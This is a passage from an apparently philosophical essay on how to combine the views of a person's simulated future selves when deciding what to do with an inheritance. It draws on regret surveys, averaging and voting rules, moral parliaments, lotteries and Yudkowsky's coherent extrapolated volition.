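The 40% in our example is much higher than most surveys suggest. Piotrowski (2021), in *How many parents regret having children*, asked 1,175 Polish parents aged 18 to 40 whether they would become parents if they could decide again. They had to answer yes or no, and 13.6% said they would not. In a second sample, of 1,280 parents aged 18 to 30, 10.7% said they would not.

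Piotrowski also reports two earlier surveys. A 2013 Gallup poll asked American parents over 45 how many children they would have if they could do it again, and 7% said none. In a 2016 survey of German parents, 8% fully agreed that they would not want children if they could choose again today, and another 11% somewhat agreed. The German figure for regret is therefore either 8% or 19%, depending on whether we include those who only somewhat agreed.

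In the larger age range, 27.3% of single parents reported regret, compared with 9.8% of married ones. The rate was 21.4% among parents in a bad financial situation and 13.7% among those with no money problems. Men and women reported regret about equally often. If a separation or a lost job can bring on regret, Ana may feel it in some of her runs as a mother and not in others. But the parents who reported regret also had more symptoms of depression and had suffered more abuse as children. Because Piotrowski questioned each parent only once, we can't tell whether regret makes people depressed, depression makes them regret more, or something else causes both.

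Neal and Neal (2022), in *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults*, put a roughly matching question to people without children. They surveyed 1,500 adults in Michigan and asked those who had no children and planned none whether they wished they had or could have them. About 70% of this group said no, 19% said yes, and the rest didn't know. They call those who said no *childfree* and those who said yes *childless*. In a replication with the same main title, Neal and Neal (2023) surveyed another 1,000 adults and found shares of about 74%, 15% and 11%.

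So most parents would have children again, and most people who have no children and plan none don't wish for any. Self-selection could explain this pattern, as with emigrants, so it doesn't show that living either life leads people to prefer it. Suppose that, whichever life they led, half of the population would prefer parenthood and the other half would prefer a life without children. If everyone chose accordingly, both groups would be satisfied, although no one's preference depended on the life they chose.

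People can also leave one group for the other. In Neal and Neal's survey, childfree women who said they had decided before age 20 were nearly 39 on average, which suggests that the decision can last. But as Neal and Neal point out, women who changed their minds and became mothers no longer count as childfree, so the survey can't show how many did.

Evidence about satisfaction is less direct. The 2023 study used the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" to compare regret among parents and childfree people aged 70 or over. A difference between the groups would be hard to interpret, because a woman may be happy to have had no children and still wish she had chosen another career.

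All these surveys rely on what people are willing to say and able to imagine. A parent may be ashamed to admit regret, even to herself. She may also hear a question about her choice as a question about whether her child should exist. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that women can rationally rely on what others tell them about the value of parenthood. She also discusses the objection that parents who are glad their children exist may be unreliable witnesses.

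### What each run should record

The simulator can tell the patterns apart only by asking every older Ana to rate the lives she didn't lead as well as her own. Suppose the mother and the other Ana each rate their own life 4. If each rates the other's life 3, they are unhappy but neither would swap. If each rates it 7, Ana's wish is muddled. Bykvist's standard treats these two cases alike because it uses only each Ana's rating of her own life.

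The simulator should also ask for reasons. A mother who rates parenthood highly because she can't imagine a world without her daughter gives weaker evidence than one who says the work of raising a child suited her. Railton's precaution helps here too, because the 30-year-old the mother is advising has no daughter yet. The simulator should ask more than once, since a mother's answers may change with age.

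Some apparent muddle is ignorance. An Ana without children may rate parenthood 7 because she imagines the school plays and forgets the broken nights. The simulator could show her a record of a run in which she had children, including how she felt about it, and ask her to rate both lives again. Bykvist explains why this would work for some wishes but not others. A bachelor may want to marry only if he would still want to be married afterwards, and will lose interest when he learns that he wouldn't. But if he wants to marry because he believes marriage is sacred, learning that he would stop believing this needn't change his mind. In the same way, Ana wants to be honest in old age even if she will have stopped caring about honesty by then.

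With three options, comparing them two at a time can miss muddle completely. Suppose the older Anas rank the uses of the inheritance like this:

- The Ana who kept it for her children ranks spending it on a new life first, keeping it second and giving it away third.
- The Ana who gave it away ranks keeping it first, giving it away second and a new life third.
- The Ana who spent it on a new life ranks giving it away first, a new life second and keeping it third.

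The Ana who kept the money and the one who gave it away both prefer keeping it to giving it away. The one who gave it away and the one with the new life both prefer giving it away to a new life. The one with the new life and the one who kept the money both prefer a new life to keeping it. Bykvist uses rankings with this structure to show that shared preferences can be circular. Each pair agrees about their own two choices, but all three Anas wish they had done something else with the money, and we can see this only if each of them ranks all three options.

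## Combining the resulting values by averaging, voting or lot

Suppose that after a hundred simulated runs, 50 of the older Anas want the 30-year-old to keep the inheritance for children, 30 want her to give it away, and 20 want her to spend it on a new life. There are several ways to turn these answers into one decision, and which makes sense depends on why the Anas disagree.

### Why the Anas disagree

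The runs might be *imperfect measurements of one right answer*. If ten thermometers in a room show slightly different temperatures, their average is usually closer to the truth than a typical single reading, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Votes can work the same way. If one of two uses of the money is right, and each older Ana independently has a 60% chance of picking it, a majority of 101 Anas would be right about 98% of the time. This reasoning should appeal most to people who think value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

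Pooling works badly when the Anas share their errors, and they easily can, because every run starts from the same woman on the same simulator. If Ana grew up hearing that charities waste money, most of the older Anas may still believe it. Suppose each Ana's estimate of the right share to give away has an error with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between any two Anas' errors is 0.25. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to about 11 points, but averaging a thousand only reduces it to 10. The problem is worse if a shared prejudice leaves each Ana with a 40% chance of being right, because a majority vote among 101 of them would then be wrong about 98% of the time.

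Idealizing subjectivists object more basically that there is no right answer for the runs to measure. But even they can pool the Anas' beliefs about facts, such as whether a hospice is well run. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) explains why facts and values need different treatment when one person decides for a group. Everyone wants true beliefs, so nobody can complain if the decider relies on her own beliefs after treating theirs as evidence, but they could complain if she relied only on her own values.

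The Anas might instead be *people Ana could become*. Someone like one of these women will have to live with the decision, and Ana doesn't know which. The usual way to deal with this kind of ignorance is to weight each possibility by its probability. Pettigrew points out that ordinary expected utility is already an average of this sort. For each way the world might be, we can imagine a version of you who knows it is that way. The expected utility of an option is the average of these versions' ratings of it, each weighted by how likely you think her world is.

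This reasoning doesn't apply if the Anas in the runs aren't people she is likely to become. If we have her employer transfer her abroad in half of the runs, half of the older Anas will be emigrants because of our experiment, and we will have to reweight the runs to match her real chance of emigrating. That chance also depends on what she does with the money, so we need a separate probability of each branch for each option.

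A more serious objection is that a life being more probable doesn't make it a better guide to what matters. Consider again the girl whose family won't let her go to school, and whose most likely future selves are content with that. Someone who weights by probability can answer that the weights measure who will probably have to live with the result, not who is wisest, and that we can correct the likely selves' ignorance before we count them. This answer works for the girl if learning more would change her future selves' minds. If it wouldn't, her bad luck still affects the decision through the weights.

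A third possibility is that Ana's runs lead to *several equally legitimate outlooks*. If a chance meeting leads her to a religious life in 5% of her runs, the rarity of the meeting is not evidence against religion. An idealizing subjectivist who thinks the religious Ana and the others are equally well idealized has no reason to prefer any of them, and so may look for a compromise that is fair to each.

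Giving each outlook an equal say requires counting outlooks, which is harder than counting runs. Suppose 90 simulated Anas are devoted to their families and 10 to their religion. If these are two outlooks, religion gets half the say. But if half of the family-minded Anas care mostly about their children and half mostly about their parents, we could count three outlooks, and religion gets a third. It is also unclear whom a compromise would be fair to, because ignoring the wishes of a woman who will never exist doesn't wrong her. I think the best answer is the 30-year-old Ana, who could have become any of them and shouldn't have to follow one because of an accident.

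Each of these explanations can be true of some disagreements, and the simulator could help to tell them apart by showing the Anas each other's lives. If two of them then agree, at least one had been mistaken or ignorant. The mother who wants a bigger house and the mother who wants to pay the hospital may each say that the other is right for her own child. They agree about what matters but are giving advice for different futures, so it makes sense to weight their advice by how likely those futures are. If two Anas still disagree about what the 30-year-old should do in the same circumstances, their outlooks conflict.

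### Averaging the ratings

To average the Anas' values, we ask each of them to rate every option, multiply each rating by that Ana's weight, and add up the results:

V(a) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(a)

Here uᵢ(a) is the rating that the Ana in run i gives to option a, wᵢ is her weight, and the weights add up to 1. Ana chooses the option with the highest V. Suppose there are two kinds of Ana, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first rates keeping the money 8 and giving it away 5, while the second rates them 3 and 9. Keeping the money scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3, or 6.0, and giving it away scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9, or 6.6. Giving it away wins because the second kind of Ana feels more strongly, even though the first kind has more weight and would rather keep the money.

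Yudkowsky wants strength of feeling to count in a similar way when humanity disagrees. He says a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of people might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%, so coherence isn't a simple majority vote. He gives no formula, but in an average weighted by strength of feeling, the minority would have to care more than six times as much to outweigh the majority.

Pettigrew gives the fullest defence of averaging for a single person. He had spent more than ten years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. His solution was to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, and to average what they want. One of his examples closely resembles Ana's situation. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his pension to effective charities after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He would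 like to accept, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If only his present values count, he should sign, and the retired Fernando has no say in how his pension is used.

Pettigrew argues for taking an average, rather than the median or something more complicated, because a group's ratings should be no further from its members' ratings than they have to be. Suppose Omar, Pepijn and Quentin rate going to the cinema 3, 8 and 6, and playing darts 6, 9 and 3. If the proposed group ratings are 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts, changing the 1 to a 4 brings them closer to all three people's ratings. Pettigrew shows that any set of ratings that isn't a weighted average of the members' ratings can be brought closer to all of them, while any change to a weighted average takes it further from at least one member's. This holds if we measure distance between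 ratings as we measure it between points on a map, and he defends that measure at length.

The proof leaves open which weights Ana should use. A weighted average can give the 30-year-old all the weight and everyone else none, so the proof alone doesn't require Ana to count her future selves' values. The case for counting them depends on the thought that they would have a complaint if she ignored them.

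Pettigrew's own rule differs from the formula above in one important way. He averages the ratings of the selves who exist in each possible future, and then weights the futures by their probability:

V(a) = Σ P(s, if you choose a) × Σ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(a)

Here s is a possible future, and αₛ,ᵢ and Uₛ,ᵢ are the weight and the ratings of the self at time i in that future. His example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently rates police work 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate police work 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should therefore join the police unless her present values have more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the weight.

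As a police officer, Aneri would rate conservation only 1, but Pettigrew's calculation leaves this rating out because that version of her exists only in the future where she joined the police. Bykvist's standard leaves out such ratings too, though Pettigrew also counts the present Aneri's ratings. In the simpler formula, every Ana rates every option, including lives she didn't lead. That formula suits someone who sees the Anas as advisors, while Pettigrew's suits someone who sees them as people who will have to live with the result.

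### When nobody holds the average view

One common objection to averaging is that the result may be a view that no Ana holds. Suppose half of them want to keep 70% of the inheritance, because their child's treatment costs that much and a smaller sum would hardly help. The other half want to keep 30%. If we average the amounts, Ana keeps 50%, which is too little to pay for the treatment and more than the other Anas want. The formula averages ratings, though, and not amounts:

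| Share kept | Ana whose child needs treatment | Other Ana | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 70% | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |

Keeping 50% ranks last. Averaging can therefore avoid a useless halfway option, as long as the Anas rate each option as a whole.

The objection has more force against the average as an account of what is good for Ana. If half of the Anas are devout and half think religion is a waste of time, the average is a lukewarm interest in religion that all of them might find absurd. Idealizing subjectivists can't say that this interest shows what is valuable for her, because no idealized Ana has it. They could say instead that value depends on the average of all of a person's idealized selves, but that is a different theory and would need its own defence. Someone who only has to decide what to do with the money can ignore this problem, just as a couple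 with different tastes can compromise on a holiday that neither would have chosen alone.

### Putting the Anas on a common scale

So far we have assumed that an 8 from one simulated Ana means the same as an 8 from another. Bykvist thinks we make such comparisons all the time, but we still need a way to make them for Ana.

The standard way to put numbers on preferences uses gambles. We score an Ana's worst option 0 and her best 100. If she is indifferent between giving the money away for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of her best option and a 40% chance of her worst, giving it away scores 60. This shows how her preferences compare with each other, but not how they compare with another Ana's. Averaging the scores of two Anas could be like averaging one temperature in Celsius with another in Fahrenheit. The same problem arises when we compare different people. Pettigrew credits the philosopher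 R. A. Briggs with first raising it for one person's earlier and later selves, in 2015.

How much we need to know about the Anas' rating scales depends on the formula. If every Ana rates every option, we only need a point to be worth the same on each scale. Adding 5 to all of one Ana's ratings would raise every option's average equally, so the order wouldn't change. Under Pettigrew's rule, the scales must also share a zero. Adding 5 to all the police officer's ratings would raise only the police career's score, because she isn't there to rate the other career.

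One solution is *range normalization*, which scores each Ana's worst option 0 and her best option 1. If an Ana rates keeping the money 8, giving it away 6 and a new life 4, their normalized scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. But if we add burning the money, which she rates −12, the original three score 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Her preference for keeping the money over giving it away now counts only a fifth as much, because of an option that nobody would choose. In a similar example from Pettigrew, a man called Michael keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each one becomes his new worst outcome, so his score for eating a lemon ice cream keeps rising, although he likes it no more than before.

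*Variance normalization* rescales the ratings so that every Ana's have the same standard deviation across the options. Suppose there are four options, and one Ana rates a single option 10 and the rest 0, while another rates two options 10 and two 0. Range normalization treats the difference between a 10 and a 0 as equal for both. Variance normalization makes it about 15% larger for the first Ana, because her standard deviation is 4.3 and the other's is 5. This compensates for her expressing a preference between fewer pairs of options. But her standard deviation still depends on the list, and would change if we listed three similar charities separately.

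Both methods treat every Ana as if she cared equally about the decision. If one hardly minds what happens to the money and another is desperate to pay for her child's treatment, normalizing counts their preferences as equally strong. This may be fair if we think of them as outlooks with a right to an equal say, but if they are people Ana could become, it ignores how much more the choice matters to one than to the other.

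Another approach is to ask one person to compare the lives by imagining living each of them. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) starts from the economist John Harsanyi's idea that an observer can imagine being different people and rank their whole lives. If Ana could say whether she would rather be the devout Ana with the money gone or the mother with a smaller house, her answers would put both lives on one scale. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that such preferences make more sense than critics have supposed, but still aren't a promising basis for comparing people's well-being. Pettigrew worries that our empathy is most likely to fail in the decisions that would change us most, which are also the ones where we most need the comparison.

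We might also look for something that Ana values equally at both ages, such as chocolate ice cream, and use it to line up the two scales. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested a similar method for comparing moral theories. Pettigrew explains that this won't work for Aneri because, once she is a police officer, she assumes that a life with chocolate ice cream in it is also a life as a police officer, so she rates it higher than she used to. To avoid this, we would have to describe the whole life, but she now values nearly every whole life differently.

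His own solution is for the older self to compare differences. Suppose the 30-year-old rates giving the money away 6 and keeping it 4. An older Ana might say, "I value keeping it more than I did at 30, by as much as I preferred giving it away back then." She therefore rates keeping it 6 on the 30-year-old's scale. A second such comparison, about another option, fixes the zero and the size of a point, and the gambles give us the rest of her ratings.

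This works particularly well for simulated lives, because every older Ana began as the same 30-year-old. If each of them compares her feelings now with those she had at 30, we can put all their feelings on the 30-year-old's scale without asking any of them to imagine another's life. But they have to remember how strongly they felt decades ago, and people who have changed a lot may remember this badly. We could check their memories against their behaviour. Pettigrew holds that stronger desires produce stronger hopes, worse disappointments and a greater willingness to take risks, and an accurate simulator would show all of these. Even then, if an older Ana is calmer about everything, we may not know whether she cares less or has just become harder to upset.

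### A parliament of Anas

Voting and bargaining can avoid this problem because they can work without anyone comparing how strongly different Anas feel. The parliament of different versions of one person, described earlier, comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, *Moral Uncertainty*, 2020). Bostrom (2009) offered the parliament as a metaphor that he thought was roughly right but not fully worked out. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide.

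For Ana, the delegates would represent the values in her runs. If the runs are possible futures, each set of values gets seats in proportion to its probability. If they are equally legitimate outlooks, each outlook gets the same number of seats.

The bargaining matters because Ana's inheritance raises more than one question. Suppose it includes her grandmother's house. The delegates who want to keep the money for children don't care who owns the house, while those who want a new life care most about keeping it in the family. The first group can vote to keep the house in exchange for the second group's support on the money. Each group gets what it cares about most and only has to know its own priorities.

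Under majority voting, a group of delegates with 51 of the 100 seats can win every vote, so it has no reason to trade. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a system based on *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. The group with 51 seats would then lose almost half the time, so it has a reason to offer the others something. In a variant, the delegates bargain as if the result would depend on chance, but the option with the most votes always wins.

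Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make the idea more precise by using the mathematics of bargaining. A well-known solution, due to John Nash, is to choose the option that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁(a) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^w₂ × …

Here dᵢ is delegate i's rating of what will happen if the delegates can't agree, so each bracket is what she gains from a deal. Suppose two delegates with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are dividing the inheritance. Each cares only about how much goes to her own cause, and neither gets anything without a deal. The product is largest when they divide the money 70 to 30. Doubling all of one delegate's ratings multiplies the product by the same number for every option, so the best option stays the same and the method doesn't need a common scale.

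The parliament needs a rule for what happens if the talks fail. If a charity would then get all the money, its delegate loses nothing by refusing every offer. Delegates might also make threats, such as voting to burn the money unless the others give way. A bargain reached that way depends on who has the better threat, which has little to do with fairness, so the parliament needs rules about threats as well as votes.

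One drawback of doing without a common scale is that delegates can't show how strongly they care when there are only two options and nothing to trade. Sixty Anas with a slight preference will then count for more than forty who will be miserable if they lose.

### Choosing the rule

Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a general framework, in which other ways of handling moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with different rules and procedures. The choice of rules can decide the outcome. Suppose a hundred Anas rank the three options like this:

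- 40 rank keeping the money first, giving it away second and a new life third.
- 35 rank a new life first, giving it away second and keeping it third.
- 25 rank giving it away first, a new life second and keeping it third.

Three respectable voting rules each produce a different winner. If the option with the most first places wins, Ana keeps the money. If we drop the option with the fewest first places and hold a run-off between the other two, a new life beats keeping the money by 60 votes to 40. If we compare the options two at a time, giving the money away wins by 60 to 40 against keeping it and by 65 to 35 against a new life.

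We can't settle this by letting the Anas vote on the rule, because we would need a rule for counting those votes. We met the same circularity when a wiser Ana was supposed to choose the experiences that would make her wiser. But people who can't agree on how to vote can still agree to reject a procedure that would leave all of them much worse off. If every Ana thinks that burning the money is the worst thing she could do, they will all reject a rule that might lead to it. They would probably also reject a rule that gives the whole decision to whichever run finishes first. This narrows the choice without identifying a single best rule, though several of the remaining rules may recommend the same thing.

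It also matters whether people can change the rule later. Yudkowsky admits that, under his proposal, 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. He also worries about compromise, which he regards as a rule in its own right. If people have to compromise on everything, including whether to stop compromising, they may never be able to stop. He therefore thinks the starting procedure shouldn't include steps that can't be undone. Ana can't reopen the question once she has given the money away, so she has more reason to choose her rule before she sees the results.

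### Drawing lots

Ana could pick one run at random and do what the older Ana in it wants, instead of combining the older Anas' values. With our original numbers, she would have a 50% chance of keeping the money, a 30% chance of giving it away and a 20% chance of spending it on a new life.

The main argument for a lot is that it is fair. When several people have equal claims to something they can't share, drawing lots gives each the same chance, and nobody loses because someone judged her claim to be worth less. If Ana's outlooks are equally legitimate and the decision is all or nothing, a lot treats them equally. It also needs no common scale. No Ana has a reason to lie about what she wants, since her answer matters only if the lot falls on her. As long as the lot is random, nobody can steer the result after seeing the options.

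Someone who averages never has a positive reason to draw lots. She values a lottery at the average of the values of its possible results, which can't be higher than the value of the best one. If giving the money away scores 6.6 and keeping it scores 6.0, a coin toss between them scores 6.3. She could prefer the coin toss only if she thought that fairness between outlooks also mattered, not just the value of the result.

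It is also odd to simulate a hundred lives and then pick one. If each run is equally likely to be picked, each result has the same chance as if we had simulated Ana's life once and done what she wanted at the end, which we rejected because it lets an accident decide. But Ana can use the other 99 runs to see the odds and decide whether to accept them. She can leave out runs in which the bliss machine converted her, or give each outlook an equal chance however often it occurs. If she then draws lots, she has chosen to let chance decide between options she has examined, whereas after a single run she wouldn't know there were other options.

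A lot can still select an extreme view. If one Ana in a hundred wants to spend everything on a private shrine, there is a 1% chance that the shrine will be chosen, even if the other 99 would hate it. A person who faced thousands of small decisions could expect such results to balance out, but Ana has only one inheritance. Since money is easy to divide, it may be fairer to split it between two outlooks than to give it all to the winner of the draw.

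Yudkowsky is willing to let chance decide some things. He notes that humanity's future might depend on the random seeds in the AI's program, and jokes that one seed might make you the ruler of Australia. He sees little point in fighting over which seed to use, and says he will roll thirteen six-sided dice to choose the seeds and then auction the dice on eBay. He adds that the extrapolated volition can switch to a particular seed if people can agree that they want it.

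He takes the same attitude to the bigger question of how to define extrapolated volition. Acceptable definitions might all lead to the same final version, or to several, each consistent and the best by its own standard. He suggests looking for one that clearly stands out. If none does, his response is "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. This attitude to chance is reasonable when every possible result is good enough, but it gives Ana no reason to risk a result that most of her future selves would find terrible.

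### What a combined result can hide

Combining the Anas' values can also hide whether Ana will regret her choice. In one of the earlier patterns, a mother and an Ana without children each preferred her own life. With equal weights, their ratings give both lives an average of 6. In another pattern, each preferred the other's life, and both lives average 5.5. The tie in the first pattern correctly suggests that Ana's choice doesn't matter much, because she will be happy with either life. The averages are also tied in the second pattern, but there she will wish she had chosen differently whatever she does.

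Voting can hide muddle just as well. In the earlier example, three Anas each used the money differently, and their majority preferences between pairs of options formed a circle. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. For example, if they first choose between giving the money away and spending it on a new life, giving it away wins, then loses to keeping it by two to one. Yet the Ana who kept the money would rather have spent it on a new life.

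Yudkowsky counts people's opposition as weaker if it is muddled, and we could likewise give muddled Anas less weight. This helps if only some of them are muddled. But if all of them are and we halve every weight, the relative weights stay the same, and so does the result. Ana therefore needs to know, along with any combined recommendation, how many of the Anas who took the recommended action regretted it.

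## Acting only where the simulated lives agree

Averaging, voting and drawing lots all produce a decision, even when the older Anas agree on very little. Yudkowsky proposed a more cautious rule for humanity as a whole, that a powerful AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and otherwise leave the options open until people decide.

In Arbital's examples, if nearly everyone's extrapolated self wants nobody to turn humanity into paperclips, the AI should prevent it, but if those selves want many different pizza toppings, the AI should leave toppings alone. Suppose nearly all the older Anas want 30-year-old Ana to pay off her debts and stay out of a dubious investment fund, but they disagree about children, charity and a new life. Someone acting for her under this rule would pay the debts, avoid the fund and put the rest of the money somewhere safe.

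### What waiting is for

Yudkowsky wants the AI to wait because some of humanity's possible futures may depend on decisions people haven't made yet. A wide spread in the simulated outcomes may mean the question is still open, in which case the AI shouldn't answer it for them.

This reason applies well to Ana. If she keeps the money safe until she is 40, an accident may still determine what happens to it, but that accident will have happened to her and not only to a simulated Ana.

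In 2008, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" describes which parts of an extrapolation's result an AI should act on, even when it is extrapolating only one person. Some critics had taken him to be predicting that extrapolation would lead to a single outcome, which he denied. If the person could settle into any of several stable outlooks, the AI should keep *satisficing* options open, meaning options that are good enough by every relevant standard rather than the best by one. It should not choose between the outlooks itself.

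Suppose a devout Ana rates giving everything away 10, giving half away 7 and keeping everything 2, while an Ana who is a mother rates them 1, 6 and 9. If each regards 5 as good enough, giving half away is the only option that satisfies both. Each judges the options by her own standard, so neither has to compare her feelings with the other's. The 30-year-old Ana can give half away if she has to act now, or, if she can wait, keep the money where either future Ana could still use it.

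An Ana who understood this method could claim that only her favourite option was good enough. Arbital describes a check on humanity's extrapolated wishes that addresses a similar problem. The extrapolated selves of those who contributed to the AI vote yes or no on the result, but the procedure first removes any hope of getting a better result by voting no. They therefore judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. We could ask the older Anas to judge each option in the same way.

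### Why "don't" needs less agreement than "do"

In Yudkowsky's 2004 rules, coherence means strong agreement, without strong disagreement, among many people whose wishes on the matter are neither muddled nor spread. A person's support counts for more if their emotions are stronger or their philosophy is more settled. He also wanted countering an agreement to be easier than creating one.

The more the AI's action would narrow the future, the more agreement it needs. Bringing about one particular outcome rules out almost everything else, so it takes much more agreement than preventing one bad outcome, which leaves almost everything else possible. Fewer of the older Anas should have to agree before the AI keeps the 30-year-old from handing her money to a swindler than before it makes her move to Lisbon and open a bakery.

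Spread, muddle and distance weaken recommendations more quickly than they weaken warnings. Yudkowsky supposes there is an 80% probability that our extremely distant future selves value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

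He gives no formula, but two thresholds can have a similar effect. We might act on a recommendation only if 95% of runs support it, but heed a warning if 10% do. The cheesecake is well short of the first threshold and far above the second. For a wish that the present Ana couldn't understand, we might raise the first to 99% and the second only to 15%.

The asymmetry makes sense when a mistaken warning rules out one of Ana's options and a mistaken instruction rules out every option but one. It makes less sense when the warning is just as drastic. "Don't have children" begins with "don't", but it commits Ana to one kind of life at least as firmly as "have a child" does. We therefore have to look at what each piece of advice would rule out and whether she could change her mind later.

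### Stopping without a guess

Spread and muddle both add to what Yudkowsky calls chaos. When there is too much chaos, he wants a young AI to stop rather than guess. It could leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must fail visibly and safely.

Ana's simulator could likewise report that it has no reliable answer, and why. This failure has to be visible because whoever runs the simulator may prefer to hide it. For example, the charity that hopes for her inheritance could present the most common answer as her considered wish, even if only 35% of the runs supported it.

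Ana can't pause her life, so she also needs a plan for what happens next. She might decide in advance to keep the money in savings for five years, with some available for emergencies. If she makes no plan and an uncle takes control of the account, the simulator's failure won't have been safe, even though it was visible.

### What Yudkowsky changed within two days

Two days after writing his rules on coherence and influence, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused two purposes. One was to design a starting procedure that would work out what people wanted an AI to do, and could then replace itself with something better. The other was to describe a pleasant world to live in afterwards. He now thought the rules belonged mainly to the second purpose, and called them "auxiliary dynamics".

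He worried that people might never be able to get rid of a near-unanimity requirement, just as he worried about compulsory compromise. He thought a sufficiently strong win might have to be enough to rewrite the starting procedure entirely. That procedure could still include these rules, but only if they didn't make it too hard to improve.

This worry is less serious for Ana, because she can abandon her method whenever she likes without asking the simulated Anas. Yudkowsky did not give up the idea of leaving people to decide matters on which their extrapolated selves diverge, since he repeated it in 2008. But we shouldn't put much weight on the details, because he called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

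### How Arbital treats disagreement

Arbital also recommends leaving alone the matters on which extrapolated people disagree. But if they seem to disagree about everything, it says the method may be at fault. If a procedure finds no coherent sense in which people want to avoid being turned into paperclips, for example, its designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate people and should think again. The 2004 essay, by contrast, allowed that humanity's wishes might really be too chaotic to cohere.

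Arbital's suspicion is reasonable for paperclips because we already have good reason to expect agreement about them, but we have no such reason in the case of Ana's inheritance. If she keeps changing the method until the older Anas agree, she may only be finding one that hides their differences.

Arbital also allows more help for people who disagree. If two friends ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should look for a safe juice that both like. If there isn't one, you could find a juice that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide which friend gets their preference. Arbital adds that you can at least give starving people pizza with a topping they currently like, even if your theory of helping can't reconcile everyone's wishes.

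It treats a person with inconsistent preferences similarly. Someone choosing a pizza topping may prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. You could let them choose from all three at once, work out which they would enjoy most, or leave the choice to them and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Refusing to help until their preferences are consistent would be worse than any of these.

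If every older Ana in the runs wants Ana to help her sister with the rent, but they name amounts between £200 and £900 a month, she can start with £200. None of them thinks she should pay less, and she can add more later.

### Whether longer reflection brings agreement

If the older Anas agree about very little, the rule will give the 30-year-old little guidance. The short essay *CEV* argues that extrapolating people further makes agreement harder. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. They differ more in how they vote and which charities they support, and most in how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. The essay therefore suggests first finding out what humanity agrees on, and only then extrapolating.

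A reply to the essay holds that extrapolation should mostly remove these abstract ideals, except where they would apply to "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios". Simulated lives are well suited to this, because an Ana who has nursed people in a hospice is responding to patients she has met, not just to an opinion about charity. But experience can also create disagreement, as it did for the mother who wants a bigger house and the mother who wants to pay the hospital.

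The research organization Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines a future in which advanced AI lets each person run billions of simulated reflections. Each could last for millions of simulated years and have its own starting point and way of reflecting. According to the essay, this would clear up many factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, but it is unlikely that most people would arrive at the same values.

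It argues in part that present agreement may not last. People with very different values agree that health and wealth are good, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people have to decide what to use them for. The older Anas may all agree that the 30-year-old should pay her debts and look after her health, but disagree about everything she could do after that.

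Agreement can also come from pressure to conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which ended polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If all of Ana's runs take place in one society, the older Anas may agree for a similar reason. Runs that take her to other countries could show whether they do.

Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. If they walk in straight lines that differ by one degree, the distance between them will be about 17 centimetres after ten metres and 1.7 miles after 100 miles.

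Forethought pictures reflection as at least partly a random walk. In a purely random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is ten times as large after 100 steps as after one. But if each step also takes the older Anas a tenth of the way back towards a shared view, their typical distance from that view levels off at about 2.3 times its size after one step. They never become unanimous, but they stop drifting apart. We don't know whether real reflection would have such a pull, or how strong it would be.

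Even people who reach the same moral theory may disagree about what to do. Two classical utilitarians would both want to produce as much happiness as possible, but they would still have to decide what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it and what kinds of minds could have them. Forethought calls such unsettled questions "free parameters". The way people reflect has free parameters too, such as how much weight they give to intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their present views. If no moral facts exist independently of people's attitudes, it is hard to see why everyone would settle these questions the same way. If there are such facts, Forethought thinks people are more likely to agree about them, but may find them too strange to act on.

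These arguments are not based on evidence from people who have reflected for a million years. They also concern a very demanding kind of agreement. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, and it believes that small moral disagreements could lose most of that future's value. Ana only needs some options that are good enough for most of her older selves. They could disagree about the ideal use of her money and still all accept some division of it.

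### What waiting costs

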